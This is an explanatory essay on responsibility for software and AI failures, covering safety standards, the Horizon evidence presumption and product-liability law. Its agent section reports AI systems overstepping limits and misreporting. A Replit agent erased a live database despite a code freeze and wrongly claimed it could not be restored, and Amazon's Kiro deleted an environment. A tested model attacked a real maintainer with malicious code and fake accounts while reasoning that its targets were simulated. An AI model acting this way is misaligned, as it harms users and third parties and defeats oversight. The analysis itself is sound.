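None of the school-bus violations described in the recall filing added to the injury figures, because the cars hit nobody. Even if such a fault did injure people, the average might hardly change. If it caused ten extra injury crashes, raising Waymo's total from 180 to 190, the company would still have 81 per cent fewer than human drivers. But the families of those injured would want to know why an update had made the cars drive past school buses.

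A low average injury rate is a good argument for allowing the cars on the road, since banning them might lead to more injuries. But it does not excuse a particular failure that the company could have prevented, just as a surgeon with an excellent record still has to explain leaving a sponge inside a patient. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that Robert Sumwalt, a former NTSB chair, wants self-driving cars to meet a "higher standard" than human drivers. One reason to agree is that a faulty update can affect a whole fleet, while a careless driver's mistake affects one car.

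### Two coding agents and the systems they deleted

An *AI agent* is a system in which a model takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, rather than only writing answers. Programmers use agents to write and change software. The two best-known failures of these coding agents involved business systems on which nobody's safety depended. The failures are still relevant here because in one of them the agent did something the user had explicitly forbidden.

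In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using an agent from the company Replit to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission. According to his public posts, the agent then ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

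When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". A language model produces explanations the same way it produces other text, so an explanation may not match what caused the command. Somebody still has to check it against the logs.

Replit's agent did the opposite of a clear instruction, which does not fit the idea that a computer does only what it is told. The processor executed its instructions as always, but the English instruction was only one influence on the model's output. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised and called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

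If an agent breaks a written prohibition once in every 10,000 actions and performs 1,000 actions a day, it will break the prohibition about once every ten days. But an agent without permission to access the live database cannot delete it in this way, however often it tries. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, and Replit's later separation of the databases was closer to an interlock.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division, had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system in December 2025. Kiro deleted the system's environment to recreate it. In one region of China, this caused a 13-hour interruption to a service that shows customers what they are spending. Amazon called it "user error, not AI error". It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened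 with any tool, or by hand.

Amazon was probably right about the permissions, but they explain only why Kiro was able to delete the environment, not why it chose such a drastic repair. "User error" also suggests somebody outside the company, although Amazon had made the tool, employed the engineer and managed the access controls. Amazon later required a second person to review such access to live systems, which suggests that it did not see the problem as one engineer's slip.

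### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do, including whether criminals could use them for cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gives the models access to the open internet and switches off some safety filters for these tests.

In July 2026, models in these tests acted against real people who had no part in the tests. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody at the institute had approved an attack on that project. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026).

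*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model attacked because it had mistaken real people for part of the exercise, by repeating the task in simulated versions of the original test. The model's written reasoning often concluded that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

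Given these results, simple ignorance is a poor explanation for the model's behaviour. The results do not establish that the model wanted to hurt anyone, and a model's answer to a direct question may have little influence on what it does during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, although the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. Anthropic reviewed other incidents involving its models and found two recurring problems. The models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

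### Choosing the conditions without choosing the act

People chose the conditions for each of these incidents. Waymo released the August update, Replit let its agent change a live database, somebody at Amazon granted the broad permissions, and AISI connected its test to the open internet. Most of the fixes didn't require understanding the models any better. Replit and Amazon restricted access, and AISI improved the barriers and monitoring around its tests, all steps they could have taken earlier.

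However, nobody controlled or foresaw the acts themselves. No engineer at Anthropic wrote code for making fake accounts, and no one at Replit decided that the agent should delete a database during a freeze. Developers do not yet know how to train a model that reliably stays within its limits, so failing to produce one is not careless in itself. Many of the people involved may therefore deserve no blame, such as someone who prepared a small part of the training data. Lemkin may also deserve none for the deletion, although he could have kept a live database away from an experimental tool.

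But people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the details. The owner of a dog that bites can be responsible without having predicted which visitor it would bite. Anyone who gives an unreliable agent the power to delete a database can expect that it may do so, even if they can't predict why. A developer with less control over what a model does has a stronger duty to limit what the model can reach, so the first answer seems better for Replit, Amazon and AISI, at least as a judgement about organisations. AISI has a partial excuse because it needed permissive conditions to find out what the models would do, but the maintainer had not agreed to take part.

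Waymo is harder to judge on this basis because a robotaxi has to drive among people, whereas a coding agent can do useful work without access to a live database. No permission setting can remove the danger while keeping the service, so Waymo has to depend more on training and testing. It could still restrict where its cars drove, and it did so in May before letting them back onto freeways in July.

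Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a learned system causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. None of these incidents is a clear example. The first entry into a closed lane might come closest, if Waymo had tested thoroughly and the closure was unlike anything it had encountered, but the second round in November does not fit the term.

### OpenAI's rules for going beyond instructions

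The companies that build these models no longer want them to do only what they are told. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. An earlier version, *Model Spec* (2025), gives the example of an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. The desktop is now clean, so the assistant has arguably obeyed, but OpenAI lists this as a misunderstanding of the task.

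The Spec also ranks the sources of instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from companies that build applications on its models, then those from users. A later instruction normally replaces an earlier one from the same source. Text that the model finds on a web page has no authority by itself, even if it contains a hidden command.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, the most basic being faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models that take more consequential actions need to use judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but not a complete account of their goals. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example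 of a user who wants help comparing job offers. The model may take into account that the user once mentioned wanting predictable hours, provided it makes this assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

OpenAI describes two opposite risks in a passage of its Model Spec, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", while one that "privately decides" what a person really wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI says the model should raise overlooked consequences, ask where necessary, and leave the decision to the person. The blogger complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

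A company that adopts this policy cannot escape responsibility just by saying "we never told it to do that", because it trains its models to do things that nobody has specifically told them to do. Users keep more of that defence because, although they are still responsible for giving clear instructions, they can reasonably expect a model not to treat every omission as permission.

The Model Spec is also a weaker kind of specification than the one for Ariane's guidance unit. Engineers could compare that unit's code with its requirements line by line, but OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec and then has to measure how closely they follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests for this purpose. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

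One of the new rules addresses the excuse in Mythos 5's reasoning. An OpenAI model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. The rule does not apply to Anthropic's models, and an OpenAI model might break it, so testers still have to keep the model from reaching a real software maintainer's project if they want to protect the maintainer.

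## How safety standards divide the work and the duty

Companies that make cars, aircraft and industrial controllers mostly follow published safety standards. These set out how much checking the software needs, the work required at each stage and often who must check it. The most general is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers any electrical or programmable system that protects people, and other bodies have adapted it for particular industries. The current edition dates from 2010, and a third edition is nearly finished.

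### Numbers for hardware, methods for software

IEC 61508 grades each safety function, such as cutting off a pump when a tank is nearly full, by *safety integrity level* (SIL). Each level is a range of acceptable failure rates:

| Level | Chance of dangerous failure when needed, for a function that rarely acts | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
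| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

For random hardware failures, engineers can add up the failure rates. Suppose a controller has three parts, any of which can cause a dangerous failure, with rates of 3, 4 and 5 × 10^-8 per hour. The total is 1.2 × 10^-7 per hour, which meets SIL 2 but not SIL 3. To reach SIL 3, the designers need a better part or a backup.

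Engineers have no such rates for mistakes in specification or code. In its draft of the new edition of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the IEC committee accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard instead prescribes methods, which get stricter as the level rises. From SIL 2 upwards, it highly recommends tests that execute every statement in the program, and from SIL 3, tests that execute every branch. A developer who meets all the requirements may claim that the function achieves its target rate.

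That last step is a convention, not a measurement. AECL also left programming errors out of its risk calculation for the Therac-25, but IEC 61508 at least requires the developer to work hard to find them first. The standard also sets 10^-9 dangerous failures per hour as the lowest rate anyone may claim for a single complex system. If AECL's figure of 10^-11 for the computer selecting the wrong energy was an hourly rate, it was a hundredth of that limit.

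### Unintended braking, from analysis to signature

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) applies the first stage of ISO 26262 to brakes with electronic features such as antilock control. One of the hazards it covers is unintended deceleration, which includes braking that neither the driver nor another system has requested.

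Becker and colleagues drew up 201 driving situations and rated hazards by how badly people could be hurt, how common the situation is, and how well those involved could avoid harm. ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety level, applies when all three ratings are at their worst, meaning that people could die, the situation is common, and the driver can hardly prevent the crash. Each one-step improvement in a rating lowers the level by one letter, down to A and then to ordinary quality management. They rated unintended deceleration D.

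Next, engineers write a requirement that they can test. Suppose a fault brakes the car at 6 metres per second squared. If the controller releases the brakes within 0.2 seconds, the car slows by less than 3 mph, but if it takes two seconds, the car slows by 27 mph and the driver behind may hit it. The engineers might require the controller to release any unrequested brake pressure within 0.2 seconds, switch off its electronic functions, leave the driver the mechanical brake and show a warning. Becker and colleagues derived 198 requirements for the brake system, including 91 for the control module alone, and left many thresholds for manufacturers to fill in.

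A programmer might then write a line that applies the brakes if the driver or the cruise control asks for it and the signal is valid. At ASIL D, ISO 26262 highly recommends *modified condition/decision coverage*, which means showing that each condition can change the result by itself. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough here:

| Driver asks | Cruise control asks | Signal valid | Brakes applied |
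|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |

This shows that the tests exercised the code, but it doesn't show that the code is right. The tank controller's faulty line stopped the pump only at exactly 250 centimetres. It would have passed because the tester tried readings below 250 and one of exactly 250. A reading of 251 would have exposed the bug, so developers also have to derive tests from the requirements, including values on either side of each limit.

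ISO 26262 leaves most job titles to the company. For unintended braking, the signatures would typically be these:

| Step | Work | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Rate the hazard D | Safety engineer, and a reviewer from outside the department |
| Requirement | Set the 0.2-second limit | Systems engineer, and a reviewer |
| Code | Write the check for unrequested pressure | Programmer, and a second engineer who reads it |
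| Test | Feed in false signals and time the release | Test engineer |
| Independent assessment | Recommend acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection | Assessor from outside the department |
| Release | Approve the car for production | A named person with authority to release it |
| Change control | Work out which earlier results a change affects | Project manager and safety manager, with quality staff and developers |

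At ASIL D, the assessor must not depend on the developing department for management, resources or permission to release the product. Change control is meant for cases like Waymo's August 2025 update, which disrupted how its cars behaved around school buses.

### Levels A to E in aircraft software

Aircraft makers generally follow DO-178C, which the American standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. The level depends on the worst outcome the software could contribute to, and it determines how many objectives the developer must meet:

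| Level | Worst outcome | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: possible injuries, or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, or slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 |
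| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

All of this work rests on the hazard rating, which Boeing got wrong for MCAS.

Level A is not a failure rate, although people often associate it with aviation's target of 10^-9 per flight hour. Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, explains one way to derive that number. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, together fly about ten million hours. If each aircraft has 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and none should ever occur in the fleet, each condition can occur at most about once in a billion hours. That limit applies to failures of the aircraft's systems, such as losing control of the elevators. Engineers can add up hardware failure rates to compare with it, but DO-178C gives them no rate to add for software, because its committee knew of no method for estimating one whose results it trusted.

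Some engineers go further and argue that software cannot have a failure probability, because a bug always causes a failure under the same conditions. Thomas calls this wrong, because those conditions arise at random. The tank controller fails unless a reading is exactly 250. Readings rise in steps of 15, so if the pump is equally likely to start from any whole centimetre, the controller fails in 14 fillings out of 15. Software can therefore have a failure probability, but it is extremely hard to estimate for very reliable software.

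### Testing for three billion hours

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed how hard it is. If software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λ*t*). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no worse than λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that software with that rate would survive it only 5 per cent of the time:

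e^(−λ*t*) = 0.05, so *t* = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For a rate of 10^-9 per hour, that is about 3 billion hours. One machine would have to run for roughly 342,000 years, or 10,000 machines for 34 years each.

Butler and Finelli also examined the shortcut of extrapolating from how much a program improves as testers remove its bugs. Using data from an experimental program, they calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the predicted failure rate was low enough for a flight-control system. Finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years.

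Systems already in service accumulate hours much faster. A fleet of 6,000 airliners flying ten hours a day would need about 137 years to accumulate the required hours, while a million cars driven for an hour a day would need about eight. Thomas says such a record can be used only if future conditions resemble past ones, somebody noticed every dangerous failure, and nobody has changed the software. Carmakers that send out regular updates rarely meet the last condition. Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4's guidance software in conditions that didn't resemble the earlier ones.

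Testing can show that software meets more modest targets. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Showing this with 99 per cent confidence takes about 4,600 failure-free demands, which testers can simulate.

### Harm when nothing has broken

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a car can also brake dangerously when every part works. For example, its radar might detect a metal bridge over the road, and the software might brake because it is specified to treat a strong echo ahead as an obstacle. ISO 21448 covers such *functional insufficiencies* in systems that depend on sensing their surroundings.

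Under ISO 21448, developers look for situations the function can't handle adequately, then improve the function or restrict where it can be used. They also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. This work would have suited Uber's test car, because no part of the car had failed. The hardest situations are those nobody has thought of. Developers search for them through test driving and simulation, but for very rare ones they face the same problem as Butler and Finelli's testers.

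Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from commands rather than broken parts. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or continue it for the wrong length of time. Finally, they look for reasons each of these dangerous cases might happen.

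Becker and colleagues used STPA alongside more traditional methods. They found 159 unsafe control actions and 722 possible causes, including 51 software errors and 162 hazardous interactions with other vehicle components. These are counts of what the analysts thought of, not of how often each cause occurs.

In one of their examples, the antilock system reduces brake pressure at a slipping wheel. The wheel's speed signal has low priority on the car's internal network, so it arrives late, and the controller keeps reducing the pressure until it receives new data. The car then brakes too little, although the sensor is accurate and the network and controller are working as designed. Unintended braking can happen in a similar way if one system signals for more braking, another signals for less, and the controller resolves the conflict badly. Uber had avoided such a conflict by switching off Volvo's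 emergency braking.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

In a safety case, the developer must explain why a car will not brake by itself, which a completed checklist does not do. The developer starts with a claim such as "unrequested braking will not slow the car by more than 3 mph", then argues that the controller detects unrequested brake pressure and releases it in time, and supports this with test results and an analysis of the code. The developer must also state any assumptions, for instance that a single electrical fault cannot disable both the controller and the device that checks it. A critic can then challenge the claim, the argument, the evidence or the assumptions.

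The draft of IEC 61508 puts the burden of proof on developers, who must demonstrate that they have met every relevant requirement. It suggests a safety case as a way to do this but does not require one. The National Academies committee advised developers to build the argument as they go, because reconstructing the evidence afterwards is expensive.

British safety regulation similarly shifts the burden of proof. Employers must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and an employer who rejects a precaution must show that its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the regulator's extreme examples, which Thomas quotes, spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 is not.

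### What operators owe

A safety case usually includes assumptions about the people who will use the system. The National Academies committee thought that if a system is safe only when people act in certain ways, developers should treat those people as part of the system and estimate how likely they are to act that way. Boeing and Uber both needed such an estimate. The draft of IEC 61508 does not cover human factors in detail, which is a serious gap because developers often rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes.

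The standard's requirements for information are clearer. The software part of the current edition, IEC (2010), sets requirements for the information and procedures that users need to operate and maintain the system. The operator must train staff to follow the procedures, and must record faults and each time a safety function had to act. An operator who modifies the software also takes on duties that normally belong to the developer.

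Maintenance can determine whether a system still meets its integrity level. Suppose the float switch on the water tank has one chance in a million of failing in any hour, and nobody notices a failure until the caretaker tests the switch. If the caretaker tests it every year, a failed switch stays broken for half a year on average, so the chance that it is broken when the tank overfills is 10^-6 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.4 per cent, which is within SIL 2. With tests only every ten years, the chance is about 4 per cent and the switch drops to SIL 1, although its developer has changed nothing.

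Operators also have to report incidents. In European aviation, for example, pilots and mechanics must report certain safety events within 72 hours. But reports protect other users only if the developer passes on the warning. AECL failed to do this after the first Therac-25 overdoses.

Finally, operators must stay within the limits the developer has stated. The caretaker who fitted a pump four times as powerful could not do this because nobody had written the limit down. Where software can enforce a limit, as Tesla's could have by refusing to engage Autopilot on unsuitable roads, the developer should have a good reason for stating it only in the manual.

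### Standards for learned components

DO-178C requires developers to trace code back to requirements, so reviewers can look for code that no requirement calls for. This tracing does not work for a trained model. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that developers infer the model's functions from data rather than coding them from requirements. Reviewers have to check the data, the training process and the results instead.

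For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It covers data, training, testing and monitoring in service. But ISO acknowledges that it cannot give detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk, because the uses vary too much and the technology changes too fast. Developers therefore have to make their own safety argument for each project, which gives them more freedom but makes the assessor's job harder. The document is a "publicly available specification", which is less settled than a full standard, and ISO has already marked it for revision.

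Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2025 draft divides AI software into three classes. Existing methods are enough for class I. Class II software must also meet ISO/IEC TS 22440, parts of which were still in draft in 2026. The draft's software requirements do not cover class III, for which engineers have no accepted way to show safety, but the draft's integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs class III software.

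Aviation has no finished standard for learned components either. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the American and European bodies writing one, were aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives the end of December as the target. The Air Current reports that the first version will cover only models that stop changing after training and that learned from examples with known answers. EUROCAE plans a separate report in 2027 on systems that learn by trial and error.

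### Does compliance replace judgement?

Critics object that people who follow a standard start asking whether they have finished the tasks instead of whether the system is safe. The National Academies committee thought that following the process for a high integrity level was not enough on its own to justify confidence in a tiny failure rate. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software's reliability is sometimes possible but seldom practical enough for a standard to require, so a developer who does only what the standard requires may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

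Preparing a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case should have revealed the fire hazard, but an official review in 2009 found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

The objection about responsibility is that nobody signs for the whole when each person signs for only one step. Even a careful analysis can divide a danger between teams. Becker and colleagues note that analysts may assume the steering works and so give a lower rating to a brake fault that turns the car. A team analysing the steering may likewise assume that the brakes work. Both assumptions are reasonable, but somebody has to check for a fault, such as a loss of power, that could disable both systems. The IEC accepts no liability for damage that results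 from relying on its standards.

Defenders of the standards can reply that people usually exercise less judgement without them. For the Therac-25, a modern standard would have required written requirements, review by a second person and an assessor who could recommend against release. Even the National Academies committee credited avionics software with an excellent record. It thought much of the benefit of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, might come from the careful safety culture that its rules encourage. The committee was making an educated guess, since it also complained of little evidence on whether certification schemes work.

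Engineers must still use judgement when they follow a standard. ISO 26262 lets them choose their own methods of analysis. Becker and colleagues could not agree on how easily drivers could control unintended acceleration, and applying the standard exposed their disagreement but could not settle it. In one situation, one analyst gave the worst rating and another the next worst, a difference of one ASIL letter.

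The case for having standards is stronger than the case against, but the critics have the better argument about what compliance proves. Compliance is good evidence that a developer did the prescribed work, but it does not excuse ignoring a danger the developer knew about. Having many people sign also makes it easier to find out who decided what, provided that one person is responsible for how their work fits together. The person who signs the release under ISO 26262 could take that responsibility, but only with the authority to delay the car and enough time to read the evidence.

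## What the law presumes about computers and whom it makes liable

Safety standards require developers to show that their software is safe. When a prosecutor relies on a computer's output, English criminal courts instead presume that the computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ariane programme made a similar assumption about its software before its rocket exploded.

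### Where the presumption came from

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 put the burden on the party relying on a computer-produced document. That party had to show that misuse had not made the document inaccurate, and that the computer either had been "operating properly" or had no fault that could have affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section without replacing it, and Parliament passed the repeal in 1999. The courts then presumed that computers were working properly, as they had long presumed of simpler machines such as traffic lights.

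The presumption is rebuttable. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), if a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on its output must prove that it was working. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to find evidence of a fault without access to the system, which usually belongs to the other side.

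Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the lawyer Paul Marshall criticised the Law Commission for relying on two false beliefs: that operators can see most computer errors, and that operators cause most of them. The Therac-25 accident at Yakima contradicts both, because the operator did nothing wrong and could not have seen that a one-byte counter had just rolled over to zero.

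### The Horizon convictions

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu built and the Post Office introduced in its branches in 1999. Nobody's physical safety depended on it. When it showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Solicitors Journal counts more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. The Post Office had argued for the change in the law when the Law Commission consulted on it. After the change, it did not have to prove that Horizon worked, and it did not tell defendants about bugs it knew of.

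In 2019 the High Court ruled on a claim by about 550 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts many times. He also found that the first version of Horizon, used until 2010, was not "remotely robust", and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing.

One bug came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. A subpostmistress recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash, but the screen did not move on, so she pressed Enter three more times. Horizon recorded another £8,000 each time. It then showed £32,000, and she appeared to have lost £24,000 that had never existed.

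Even if such errors are rare, they can make the presumption dangerous. Suppose a network of 12,000 branches produces 144,000 monthly accounts a year, and the software creates a large false shortfall in one of every 10,000. If theft causes as many large shortfalls as the software does, about 14 a year, then 99.99 per cent of all accounts are accurate, but only half of those showing a large shortfall are. A court that presumes the computer was working relies on its accuracy across all accounts, but prosecutors select the accounts with shortfalls, where errors are much more common.

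The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024. The government does not think the presumption was the main cause of the wrongful convictions. In the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, it blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that changing the presumption would not stop people misleading a court. It would not, but the presumption made it easier for the Post Office to stay silent about Horizon's errors. If the Post Office had been required to prove that Horizon was reliable, it would have had to produce its error records or actively conceal them.

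Section 69 did not protect everyone. Patricia Owen, who ran a branch that used an earlier Post Office program called Capture, was convicted of theft in 1998, while the section was still in force. Investigators later found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had caused false shortfalls (Flinders, *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*). The body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice has sent her case to the Court of Appeal. The Post Office decided to oppose the Capture appeals it had examined, arguing that it is unclear how far the prosecutions relied on Capture and that there seems to be other evidence (Flinders, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, June 2026).

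### What the government has decided since

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It proposed that any change cover output that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not material that a device records, such as text messages and photographs. It put breathalyser readings in the second group. That is hard to justify, since a breathalyser calculates a number from a sensor's signal.

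The issue returned to Parliament in March 2026, when Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords that the presumption be abolished. According to the official record, Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), her amendment would still have let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. They could have admitted other computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister, Baroness Levitt, who preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. Hansard also records that Baroness Kidron called that a "quick fix" and asked how defendants would get access to the systems used against them.

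The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, discussed the matter on 1 May. Its *Minutes* (2026) record concern about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved a narrower change for ministers to discuss with the peers, meant to make lawyers comply with existing hearsay law. Under that law, if a computer's statement depends on information a person supplied, the statement is admissible only if that information is proved accurate. The change would help with wrong data but not with a bug like Dalmellington's. The committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made on 29 June, did not change the hearsay rules.

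The committee has some reason for concern, since prosecutors use computer output in an enormous number of cases. But Chakrabarti's amendment largely dealt with this by requiring proof only after a reasonable challenge. Other countries are stricter. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords that, by the minister's own account, France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. In the United States, a proposed federal rule would hold some machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert witnesses, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended further study first.

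Machine-learning systems make both English approaches look dated, as the research project Probable Futures argued in its response to the ministry. A face-recognition system that is wrong once in 100 matches may be operating exactly as its developer expects when it identifies the wrong person. Proof that it was "operating properly" would therefore be of little use to a court, which needs to know the error rate for people and images like those in the case.

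### Negligence and strict liability

The presumption affects what a court believes happened. If a machine has injured someone, the court also has to decide who pays.

In *negligence*, the injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. A manufacturer normally owes this duty to anyone its product might foreseeably hurt, so the dispute is usually about what reasonable care required. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula under which a person is careless if they omit a precaution whose cost *B* is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a test costs £50,000 and has a 2 per cent chance of catching a fault that would otherwise cause £5 million of injuries. *P* × *L* is £100,000, which is more than the test costs, so a developer who skips it is careless.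 English judges weigh the same factors without the formula.

Negligence law does not require perfect software. Following a standard such as ISO 26262 helps a developer show reasonable care but does not prove it. If careful engineers could have overlooked the bug, an injured person may get no compensation from the developer.

*Strict product liability* removes the need to prove carelessness. Courts in the United States developed it in the 1960s, and European countries adopted it under a 1985 directive. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, so a carmaker is not liable for every crash involving its cars. In Europe, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Strict liability lets someone harmed by a bug recover compensation without identifying the engineer who should have caught it.

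The 1985 directive fitted software badly. It defined products as movable goods, and lawyers disagreed about whether a program was one. Manufacturers were also not liable if the defect probably did not exist when they first sold the product, a rule poorly suited to cars that receive new code every few months. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 still has both problems, and the Law Commission began reviewing it in 2025.

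### The new EU directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 law for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, whether the software comes inside a car or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. People can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data they do not use professionally.

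The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways. Someone who has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It then presumes that the product was defective if any of these is true:

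- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

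This nearly reverses the position of the Horizon defendants, who had to find evidence that the software was faulty while the Post Office held the records. Under the directive, a company that withholds such records from the court strengthens the case against itself.

A manufacturer remains responsible for software while it controls the updates. If an update makes a car dangerous, or the manufacturer fails to supply an update needed to keep the car safe, it cannot argue in its defence that the car was safe when it left the factory. A large enough update can count as putting a new product on the market, so some older cars may come under the new rules.

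Manufacturers still have a defence for undiscoverable defects. They must show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while they controlled the product. Showing that their own tests missed it is not enough. An ordinary coding error should rarely qualify, since a known kind of test would have revealed it. Developers of learned systems can point out that no feasible amount of testing can find every rare failure. But the defence depends on what people could have known, not on what testing would have cost, and no court has yet applied the new wording to a learned system. Member states may also withhold the defence, within limits, so the same defect could cost a company more in one country than in another.

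A directive requires governments to pass laws but does not by itself create duties between private parties. The member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass these laws, and Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot invoke the directive directly against a carmaker. They have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or sue the state for its delay.

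### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Replit, for example, could not defeat a California lawsuit merely by showing that its agent had deleted a database autonomously.

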